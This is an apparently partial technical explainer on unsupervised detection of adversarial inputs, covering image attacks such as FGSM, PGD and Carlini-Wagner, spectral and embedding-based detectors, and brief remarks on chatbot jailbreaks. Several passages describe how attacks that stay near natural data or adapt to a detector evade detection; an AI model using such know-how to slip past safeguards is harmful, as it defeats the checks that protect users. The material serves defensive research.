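# Detecting adversarial inputs without examples of attacks: spectral, embedding and stability signals

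## What is an adversarial input, and how could one be detected without examples of attacks?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker makes or chooses so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake or breaks its rules. It may be a photograph with changes too faint to see, or a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a question its developers trained it to refuse. Engineers can make the model harder to fool, and they can also add a detector, a program that flags suspicious inputs before the model acts on them. Many detectors learn from examples of attacks, so what they can detect depends on which attacks their builders collected. A detector can instead learn only what clean inputs (those no attacker has altered) look like and flag whatever deviates. Such a detector might catch attacks that nobody has seen yet, provided that attacks make inputs unusual.

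### Altered images

The best-studied adversarial inputs are adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs, usually images, changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the standard illustration, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This unnoticeable change made a network classify the panda as a gibbon.

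Write x for the clean image, a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, c for its correct class, and f for the classifier. An adversarial example is x + δ, where the perturbation δ satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure size: the number of altered pixels (L0), the straight-line distance (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. This budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each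 by at most about 3% of the brightness range.

Such a small change is enough largely because the attacker can change every input value at once and choose the direction of each change. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a model that multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the sum shifts by εmn. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They sampled images that a standard network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and found that these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for natural photographs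 of the class by the same measure. A region that large nearly fills the space, so any picture lies close to the region of any wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Four attacks recur in tests of detectors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, takes one step. It computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established projected gradient descent (PGD) as a standard test. PGD repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and brings the image back within the budget after each step. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that produces a wrong class, balancing the size of the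 change against the classifier's scores. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes with two other attacks, FAB and Square, the second of which needs only the model's outputs. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 supposedly robust classifiers, nearly all were less robust than published.

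### Swapped words and jailbreak prompts

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts the way pixels can. An attacker who wants a text classifier to misclassify a film review instead replaces a few words with near-synonyms, so that the review means the same to a human reader but the classifier changes its label. The attack can be limited by the number of words replaced or by how far the meaning may drift, but neither limit is as exact as one on pixel changes.

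A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to do what it was trained to refuse, is an adversarial input only in the wider sense. Deciding whether it worked means judging the model's reply, and the attacker may write the prompt from scratch, so there may be no clean original to compare it with. Carlini and Wagner similarly noted that audio recordings that a machine recognizes as commands but people hear as noise are not strictly adversarial examples, because they do not resemble the original input. A detector that relies on traces of a small alteration may have nothing to measure in a jailbreak.

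### What a detector can read inside a network

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. In a simple network, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed non-linear function. The resulting list of numbers represents the input at that stage and is called its embedding. An image's early embeddings stay close to its pixel values. In later layers, training has usually brought the embeddings of same-class images closer together, so the distance between two embeddings gives some indication of how similar the images' content is.

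The final layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. An attacker who raises the dog logit from 3 to 6 changes the answer from cat to dog. Detectors can work on the raw input, the embedding at any layer, or the logits, but only the raw input and the final answer are available without access to the inside of the model.

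### Scores, thresholds and errors

Whatever it reads, a detector reduces it to an anomaly score, a number that grows as an input departs from what clean inputs look like. It flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Two kinds of error follow, as in this invented test on 1,000 clean and 200 adversarial inputs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
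| Adversarial inputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. In use, the share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are, which the table cannot show.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. If three clean inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two adversarial inputs score 3 and 5, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

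A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose every adversarial input scores above 95% of the clean inputs and below the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, yet a threshold that flags only 1% of clean inputs catches no attacks. When Tramèr (2022) compared published detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he could not derive a useful bound on their robustness from a single AUROC, so he chose papers that reported error rates at actual thresholds or measured robustness directly. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports the detection rate at a threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, which is more informative than an AUROC alone.

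### Has the detector seen attacks?

Fitting a detector means using data to set the parameters of its score and its threshold. An unsupervised detector uses only clean inputs for this. It learns what is normal from one part of the clean data and sets its threshold using a held-back part, the calibration set.

A supervised detector is fitted on attacks as well as clean inputs, so its results depend on which attacks are used for fitting and testing. A same-attack detector is fitted and tested on the same attack, such as PGD, which shows that it recognises a known attack. A cross-attack detector is fitted on one attack, such as FGSM, and tested on another, such as Carlini-Wagner. Success there shows that something it learned carries over between attacks. Many detectors that papers call "attack-agnostic" are cross-attack detectors, and the name overstates how well they generalise. FGSM, PGD and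 half of AutoAttack all follow the gradient of the classifier's error within the same kind of budget, so a detector that learns one and catches another has generalised only a little.

Published categories are a poor guide to which detectors need examples of attacks, because they disagree. *KoALA* (2025) separates detectors trained on adversarial examples from detectors that use intrinsic statistics. It puts two well-known methods in the second group: LID, which examines how data points crowd around an embedding, and a 2018 method by Lee and colleagues based on Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the normal spread of the data. But *NeuroTrace* (2026) lists LID as supervised, and *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) says the same of the Mahalanobis method. That method's distances describe the features of each class and can be computed without attacks, but a classifier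 trained on clean and adversarial inputs combines the distances from different layers into a verdict. Setting a threshold can also require examples of attacks, so *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) counts thresholds learned to separate clean from adversarial samples among the attack-specific methods.

Mizrahi and colleagues trained their own detector, U-CAN, on clean images alone, but they used attack examples to choose its thresholds. For each attack, model and dataset, they picked the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. An operator who has never seen the attack cannot choose a threshold that way, so the published figures are closer to the best U-CAN could achieve than to what the operator should expect. F1 is also a lenient measure. On a test set that is half adversarial,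 a detector that flags everything scores 66.7, and one of the rival methods in their comparison scores about the same on most of the tests with a vision transformer, a common type of image network.

Attack examples can also influence a detector less obviously, through the choice of its settings. A designer who tries several layers and noise levels and keeps those that work best against PGD attacks has fitted the detector to PGD by hand, even if the training data contained no attacks. It is hard to tell from a finished paper how much of this tuning took place.

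Training a detector without attack examples can make it less accurate. *SpaNN* (2025) gives a fairly direct comparison of two versions of a detector for adversarial patches, which are attacks confined to one region of an image. One version was trained with real attacks, and the other with clean images and random inputs labelled as attacks. The version trained with real attacks was generally more accurate, but random inputs are a crude substitute for attacks, so a better method might narrow the gap. The argument for training without attack examples is that supervised detectors can lose accuracy on attacks they were not trained on, as both *KoALA* and *NeuroTrace* warn.

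### The assumption behind unsupervised detection

Clean data contain no information about what attacks look like, so an unsupervised detector can work only if attacks move inputs far enough from natural data to stand out from the ordinary variation in that data.

The idea dates to the paper that introduced the well-known panda example, in which Goodfellow and his co-authors compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution. Later authors described this geometrically. Almost none of the possible grids of pixels look like photographs, and those that do are thought to lie on or near a thin curved surface called the data manifold. On this view, adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

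Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on letters drawn by their own program, so they knew the surface exactly. The program used 1,000 fonts and shifted, stretched and rotated the letters. They attacked a classifier of those letters, then searched for the image closest to each adversarial example among all those the program could draw. The closest image was almost always the original letter, which means the perturbation had pushed the image nearly straight off the surface. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, with the surface estimated from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. The conditions were favourable, though, because the images were small and grey, with flat backgrounds where any speck is out of place, and the perturbation budget was 0.3, more than nine times the usual 8/255.

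More recently, *GeoDetect* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. Adversarial images produced embeddings with more of their energy in directions where clean embeddings usually have little. The paper's proof assumes a condition that already separates clean embeddings from adversarial ones, so the measurement is stronger evidence than the theorem.

If the assumption holds, the displacement could show up in several places. One is the image's spectrum, the division of its brightness variation into broad shading at one end and pixel-to-pixel flicker at the other; a detector would score how far that division departs from the usual one. Another is the embedding, scored by its distance from the embeddings of clean inputs. The last is stability. A detector can alter the input slightly, for instance by adding random noise η, and measure the feature drift

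‖h(x + η) − h(x)‖,

where h(x) is the embedding of x. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, give the reasoning: adversarial examples tend to sit near the boundary between two classes and to exploit brittle features, so their embeddings should respond less steadily to noise. This leans on a slightly different premise from the other two signals. An input can lie far from natural data and still be stable, if the attacker has pushed it deep into the territory of the wrong class.

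### Why the assumption might fail

An adversarial example does not have to be an unusual image. The attacker only needs a wrong answer from the model within a limit on how much the input may change. The easiest attacks produce unusual images as a by-product, but other attacks need not. Stutz and colleagues found such examples by altering the compact code from which a generative model produces an image, rather than the pixels. This changed the content of the images, giving a handwritten 8 without its tail, for instance, and the examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that approximate versions of such attacks fooled models more often than ordinary attacks did. Both papers mostly had to estimate the manifold, meaning the set of natural images, so some of these images may be less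 natural than they seem.

Attackers may also have reasons to stay near natural data besides evading detectors. An attacker without access to the target model often builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), the off-manifold part of a perturbation tends to exploit quirks of the substitute and does not help against the target. The paper proposes suppressing that part during the attack, with operations as simple as resizing the image. An attacker who knows about the detector has an even stronger reason to stay near natural data, and *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that such adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that had appeared reliable.

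The assumption can also fail because many unusual inputs are harmless. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test responds to any change in the properties it measures, so a benign shift in the incoming images may also trigger it. A foggy photograph or a question in a rare dialect may lie further from the clean data than a careful attack, and a jailbreak in plain, polite English may not be unusual.

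## Do adversarial images have an unusual spectrum?

Attacks such as FGSM and PGD tend to leave something like fine grain over an image, so its spectrum is an obvious place to look for them. Researchers use "spectral" in two senses. In image processing, a spectrum is the balance between low frequencies, which carry broad shading, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. In linear algebra, the spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues. The relevant matrix here is the covariance of pixels or embeddings, which records how their values vary together. Most spectral detectors work with the frequencies in an image.

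### Frequencies in a photograph

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves. For a greyscale image x that is N pixels wide and high, it computes

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N),

where x(m, n) is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n, and u and v count how many cycles of a wave fit down and across the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the position of the bright stripes. The squared magnitude is the wave's power. The finest horizontal wave alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so a 224-pixel image has no horizontal frequency above 112 cycles.

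In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f = √(u² + v²) is the spatial frequency. The finest detail therefore carries very little power, and noise too weak to notice at lower frequencies may be detectable there.

Adding or subtracting 8/255 at random at every pixel of an image creates a perturbation with a variance of (8/255)², or 0.00098. For a 224 × 224 greyscale image whose pixel values have a variance of 0.06, that is 1.6% of the image's variance. Because the signs are random, the perturbation's variance spreads evenly over all 224² = 50,176 waves, at about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ each. If the image's power at frequency f is A/f², A must be about 0.0018 for the powers to add up to 0.06. The image's power at the highest horizontal frequency is then 0.0018/112², or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the perturbation has between 13% and 14% as much. It has about 3% as much as the image at half that frequency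 and about 0.1% at a tenth of it.

An extra 13% is hard to spot because the strengths of the fine waves rise and fall together. Nearly all of them are strong in a photograph of gravel and weak in one of a clear sky. If they varied independently, a detector could average over thousands of them. The rate at which power falls also differs between photographs. If it fell as 1/f^1.95 instead of 1/f², with the same total variance, the power at the highest horizontal frequency would rise by about as much as the attack raises it, and ordinary photographs differ by considerably more than that. A threshold high enough to pass clean pictures of gravel will therefore also pass many attacked pictures of smoother subjects. The shape of the spectrum provides a little more evidence, since random noise stops the power from falling at the highest frequencies, but noise from a camera's sensor has a similar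 effect.

### Detectors fitted on attacked images

The best-known supervised frequency detectors avoid this problem by learning from attacked images which small differences matter. Their results show how much information about an attack the spectrum contains, but an operator without attack examples can expect to extract less of it.

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked VGG-16, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. They kept only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, which gave about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images for CIFAR-10. For each attack, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The inputs were the magnitudes of all the waves in each colour channel.

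On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 0.997 against FGSM and 0.979 against PGD, both with a budget of 0.03, or just under 8/255. Its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.561, barely better than guessing. The precision and detection rates in the paper imply that it flagged about 2% of clean images in the FGSM test, 6% in the PGD test and 42% in the Carlini-Wagner test. A version that used the phases of the waves did no better than chance against any attack.

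Harder and colleagues also applied the transform to feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional network produces at each layer. Using the phases of feature maps from several layers, they raised the AUROC against Carlini-Wagner to 0.933 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they used a single layer near the end of the network and reached 0.840. Later layers worked much better against DeepFool, an attack that pushes an image just over the nearest class boundary: magnitudes from the first layers gave an AUROC of 0.62, and those from the last layers gave 0.95. The attack left little trace in the image itself, and the detector mostly picked up the attack's effect on the network.

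The image detector fitted on FGSM also detected PGD well, with an AUROC of 0.975. Harder and colleagues tested such transfers only between similar attacks, so they did not try a detector fitted on FGSM against Carlini-Wagner. One of the feature-map detectors scored 0.331, worse than guessing, when fitted on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DeepFool, even though both attacks search for small perturbations.

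Several of the same researchers tested this approach on AutoAttack in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021). They again fitted classifiers on the Fourier magnitudes of clean and attacked images. For attacks with a budget of 8/255, their image detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs. The 99.3% is a detection rate, although they call it an accuracy in the abstract. If half the test images were clean, the F1 scores imply that the detector flagged about 4% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet. A detector that used feature maps did much better on ImageNet, catching 98.7% of attacks while flagging roughly 5% of clean images.

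Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. At 2/255 on ImageNet, the attack still fooled the classifier every time, but the image detector's F1 score fell to 60.2, below the 66.7 that a detector gets by flagging everything. Detection also depended on the type of attack. AutoAttack's standard mode runs four attacks in order and tries each one only on images where the previous ones failed, so most of the images in the main test probably came from the first attack, a version of PGD. When Lorenz and colleagues tested the four separately on CIFAR-10, the image detector scored 94 and 91 against the two versions of PGD but only 60 against FAB and 64 against Square.

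Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, added a map of local entropy, which measures how disordered the pixels are in each neighbourhood, to the Fourier magnitudes and phases. They trained a small neural network on all of these. Their abstract gives 99% accuracy for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and 50% for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. That comparison changes both the attack and the dataset, but the full results separate them:

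| Accuracy of the detector (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| PGD | 99.2 | 96.7 |
| DeepFool | 72.6 | 51.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.6 | 50.7 |

The choice of attack accounts for most of the fall in detection. Moving to larger images hardly affected the detection of FGSM, while switching from FGSM to Carlini-Wagner lowered detection by 37 points on CIFAR-10 alone. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the perturbations, since DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for about the smallest change that fools the model. On ImageNet, the average change from Carlini-Wagner was roughly 150 times smaller than that from FGSM. Larger images also spread the perturbation over more pixels, so each pixel needs to change less. The average Carlini-Wagner perturbation was about 15 times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

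*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an exception to this pattern. It reduces each image to 51 numbers, nine of them from the Fourier spectrum and most of the others from brightness gradients, and trains small classifiers on clean and attacked images. The researchers report up to 99.7% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Better features alone are unlikely to explain a jump from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations may have been larger than those in the 2021 tests, or the clean and attacked images may have differed in some other way, such as how the researchers processed them.

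The transfer tests in *FeatureLens* also show that a threshold learned from one attack can be wrong for another. A small neural network fitted on Carlini-Wagner ranked the images almost perfectly on DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial images, with an AUROC of 0.992, but its accuracy at the learned threshold was only 86%.

### Which frequencies attacks use

An attack adds whatever frequencies change the classifier's answer with the smallest perturbation, and these depend on the classifier and on how the perturbation is limited. Under an L∞ limit, FGSM changes every pixel as much as it can, including pixels that matter little, so the result looks noisy. Under an L2 limit, changing an unimportant pixel leaves less room to change important ones, so the attack follows the patterns to which the classifier responds, some of which may be quite broad.

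Harder and colleagues concluded that attacks appear mainly in the middle frequencies. Against an iterated version of FGSM, their detector had an AUROC of about 0.98 when given only one of the two middle quarters of the spectrum, but 0.54 with the lowest quarter and 0.59 with the highest. However, the bands are labeled from 0 to 32, and a 32-pixel image has no horizontal frequency above 16 cycles. In the raw output of the transform, positions above 16 repeat the lower frequencies in reverse order, so the middle positions hold the finest detail and both ends hold broad shading. The two middle bands have similar scores, as do the two outer ones, which is consistent with the labels being raw positions. If they are, the experiment suggests that attacks appear mainly in the high frequencies.

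Experiments on CLIP, the image-and-text model, show more clearly how much larger low-frequency attacks must be. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted attacks to particular frequency bands. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with 2/255, and it left visible ripples in the image. They also found that about 90% of the energy in CLIP's gradients, which attacks follow, lies at middle and high frequencies. The 90% figure is less striking than it sounds because most of the waves that make up an image are fine ones. In a 224-pixel image, only about 10% of all waves lie within a radius of 40 around zero frequency, so if the paper draws its boundary near there, pure noise would also have about 90% of its energy at middle and high frequencies.

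Some attacks even reduce fine detail. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) examines an attack hidden in the weights of a super-resolution model, a network that sharpens low-resolution images before a classifier receives them. The altered network produces a sharp picture that the classifier gets wrong. Reid and colleagues averaged the power over all directions to get 256 values per image and trained a detector on clean and attacked outputs. A detector trained on outputs from two kinds of super-resolution network, EDSR and SwinIR, missed every attacked image from a third, SRCNN. The attacks on EDSR and SwinIR had added power at the highest frequencies, while the attack on SRCNN had mostly lowered it. Adding SRCNN outputs to the training data raised accuracy on them from 50% to 86%. A detector that flags only an excess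 of fine detail would also miss attacks like the one on SRCNN, even if it had not been fitted on any attacks.

### What compression and resizing remove

Most images are processed before they reach a classifier, and the usual kinds of processing remove fine detail first. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are larger for finer detail because people notice errors there less. *SRAP* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs of faces from manipulation, counts a coefficient as high-frequency if its step in JPEG's standard brightness table is 40 or more.

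With a step of 40, a coefficient smaller than 20 is rounded to zero. Random changes of 8 brightness levels in a greyscale image produce coefficients with a standard deviation of 8, so rounding removes almost all of the perturbation's fine detail wherever the picture has little of its own. The steps at the lowest frequencies are smaller, about 10 to 16, so more of the perturbation survives there. Higher quality settings use smaller steps and preserve more of it at every frequency.

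Compression weakens the attack as well as the evidence of it. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM images before and after JPEG2000 compression, which uses a different transform from JPEG but also discards fine detail. Accuracy rose from 63% to 82%. On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, it rose from 52% to 67%, still below the 73% for clean compressed images. Part of the gain may have come from retraining the network on compressed images. Some attacks evidently still succeed after compression, and these leave less evidence for a frequency detector to find.

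Reducing an image to half its width removes all horizontal frequencies above half the old maximum. In the worked example, the perturbation had 13% to 14% of the natural power at the highest horizontal frequency but only about 3% at the highest one that remains. Enlarging an image creates new pixels by blending old ones, which leaves the highest frequencies nearly empty, so a clean enlarged image has an unusual spectrum of its own. Resizing doesn't weaken the signal if the attacker can alter the image afterward, directly at the classifier's input. Many experiments create their adversarial examples at that point, but someone who uploads a file to a website usually can't alter the image there.

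### Spectral detectors without attack examples

A frequency detector fitted on clean images alone is easy to describe, but there is little evidence on how well one works. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes a score that needs no training:

T(x) = (gradient energy of x) / (sum of squared pixel values of x).

The gradient energy is the sum of squared differences in brightness between nearby pixels, computed with a more accurate formula than simple subtraction. Taking differences multiplies the power at each frequency f by roughly f², which offsets the natural 1/f² decline in power and gives fine detail as much weight as broad shading. An operator would set the threshold on a calibration set.

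Corbino tested the score on one photograph, a standard test image of peppers. With a budget of 16/255, FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the formula, and PGD raised it to about twice the clean value. A smooth wave of the same amplitude, included as a control, changed T by only about 1%. A single clean image cannot provide a false-positive rate, and this one is probably favourable because peppers have large smooth surfaces. On the 1/f² image of the worked example, random ±16/255 noise would raise T by only about a third. PGD is also a concern because it fooled the classifier more convincingly than FGSM while adding less fine detail.

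Nie and colleagues also use the high frequencies, but they test whether CLIP's embedding depends on the fine detail those frequencies carry. They blur the image with a low-pass filter, which weakens the higher frequencies, and measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the blurred copy, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. If the similarity falls below 0.85, they treat the image as adversarial and try to repair it. The embeddings of clean images, and of images with random noise of up to 4/255, stayed similar after blurring, whereas those of attacked images changed sharply. This avoids the difficulty with gravel and sensor noise, because an image can contain plenty of fine detail without its embedding depending on it. However, the detector needs access to the model.

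Against PGD with a budget of 1/255, the AUROC was above 0.95 on all 15 datasets in the detection test. Running times give a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. Clean images took 4.16 milliseconds on average with the defence and 3.37 without it. Attacked images, most of which went through the repair step, took 26.18. If repairing a clean image takes as long as repairing an attacked one, the detector flagged at most 3% or 4% of the clean images in that timing test. The rate probably varies with what the images show. The whole defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points on average, but by 2.9 points on photographs of food and 2.5 on car models, where fine detail may distinguish the classes.

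The method needs no training, but attack examples may have influenced its settings, because Nie and colleagues compared several thresholds and filter sizes on both clean and attacked images. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas compare a network's response to an image with a second network's response to a compressed copy. They set their detection threshold so that every clean test image passed, which guaranteed a false-positive rate of zero on those images. The rate on new images could be higher.

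### Directions in which clean images rarely vary

Eigenvalues offer another way to define what is unusual, and they need only clean data. Principal component analysis treats each image as one long vector and computes the covariance matrix of a clean collection. The matrix's eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the clean images along vᵢ. With the components sorted from largest variance to smallest, a detector can score an input x by

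s(x) = Σ (vᵢ · (x − μ))² / λᵢ, summed over i > k,

where μ is the average clean image. The score ignores the first k components, along which images naturally differ a great deal, and measures the others against their usual variance.

A small perturbation can stand out in those later components. Adding or subtracting 8/255 at random from each pixel value typically moves an image by about 0.03 along any one direction. That shift would be too small to detect along a leading component with a standard deviation of 5 across clean images, but it would be three standard deviations along a late component with a standard deviation of 0.01. An image may have thousands of such late components.

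Hendrycks and Gimpel used this idea in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) and found that adversarial images put unusually large weights on the late components. According to Harder and colleagues, however, later tests often found that detectors based on principal components or similar statistics worked only on simple problems such as MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Detection is easier on MNIST because the borders around the digits are almost always black, so almost any change there is an outlier. Natural photographs have no such borders, and their principal components look much like Fourier waves. The late components are mostly fine detail, so the differences between gravel and sky are a problem here too. The score can also be computed on embeddings, where a direction with little variance need not correspond to fine detail. The sum of the score over all components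 is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses a method with a similar name to find poisoned training data. These are images that an attacker has marked with a small pattern and given a false label, so that the trained network will assign that label to other images with the pattern. For each label, the method collects the embeddings of all its training images, finds the direction of greatest variance and removes the images that lie furthest along it. The poisoned images stand out because there are many of them and their shared pattern shifts their embeddings in a common direction. A single adversarial image that arrives after training is not part of such a group, and is more likely to stand out in directions where clean images hardly vary.

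## Do adversarial inputs land in unusual places inside the network?

A Carlini-Wagner attack may leave almost no detectable trace in the pixels, but to change the classifier's answer, it must change the embeddings that the network computes somewhere between the image and the logits. A detector can look for that change by measuring how far an input's embedding lies from those of clean images.

### Between cat and dog

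A classifier assigns a class to every possible embedding, but clean images produce only a small fraction of them. For example, a network's last embedding might have only two numbers, one for cat features and one for dog features, with the larger number determining the class. Clean cat images cluster around (4, 0) and clean dog images around (0, 4). An attack that adds dog features to a cat image without removing the cat features might move its embedding to (4, 5). The network would then classify the image as a dog, even though its embedding is more than four units from the centre of either cluster.

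Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) describe three cases in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and this is the easiest to detect. In another, the attacked image lies close to the boundary between the classes and near both clusters. In the third, it lies in a pocket of the region classified as dog, well away from the boundary and close to clean dogs, and they expected detection there to be very difficult. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, they followed a few images through the steps of BIM, an iterated version of FGSM. The density of clean embeddings around each image fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the network changed its answer. Stopping the attack at that point leaves the image between the classes, while further steps move it towards ordinary examples of the wrong class.

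The shift may appear suddenly between one layer and the next. An attacked image has nearly the same pixels as the original, so their early embeddings are also similar. If each layer doubled the difference between the two, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand, and half of the final difference would arise in the last layer. Real networks are less regular, but Harder and colleagues could detect DeepFool far better from the last layers than from the first, which is consistent with this pattern. Other attacks are detectable in early layers. Most detectors therefore use several layers and need to weight them, often using attack examples to choose the weights.

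### Density and distance

Feinman and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which adds up how close an embedding is to each training image of the class that the network predicts:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, one at 2σ contributes 0.02, and one at 3σ about 0.0001, so the sum depends mostly on how many training images lie within about σ. A low density is suspicious. If σ is too small, many clean images have no neighbours and look suspicious too. If σ is too large, attacked images have about as many neighbours as clean ones.

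Feinman and colleagues computed the density in the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to have a simpler shape than in the pixels. They combined it with a measure of how much the network's answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. The combination had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and between 0.85 and 0.93 across several tasks. These tests were stricter than most because the clean side included images with random noise, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting noise. The final detector was a logistic regression on the two measures, which needs labelled attacks as well as clean images for training, although Feinman and colleagues call the method oblivious to the attack algorithm. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also describes it as a trained linear detector. The density on its own needs only clean data.

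Kernel density treats every direction in the embedding alike. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. For class c, its square is

D_c(x)² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average embedding of the class's clean images and Σ is the covariance matrix. The anomaly score is the smallest of these values over all classes.

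Suppose a class is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two coordinates vary independently. The formula then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the point (10, 0) lies at distance 10/10 = 1 and the point (0, 5) at distance 5/1 = 5. The second point is farther from the centre by this measure, although it is nearer in plain distance (5 instead of 10). It is also more unusual if the coordinates follow a bell curve, because about a third of clean images then lie at least 10 from the centre horizontally, and practically none lie at least 5 from it vertically.

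The best-known version comes from Lee and colleagues in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They assumed that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, and that all the clouds have the same spread, described by one covariance matrix. Sharing the matrix is partly a practical necessity, because for an embedding of 512 numbers it has 131,328 separate entries, more than the images of a single class can usually determine. To check the assumption, they classified images by the nearest class centre. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this worked as well as softmax or better. The result is reassuring about the centres of the clouds but is much weaker evidence about their sparse outer regions, where a detector has to work.

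Lee and colleagues computed the distance at several layers and combined the results using weights from a logistic regression. They trained the regression to distinguish clean and noisy images from FGSM images, according to *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University.

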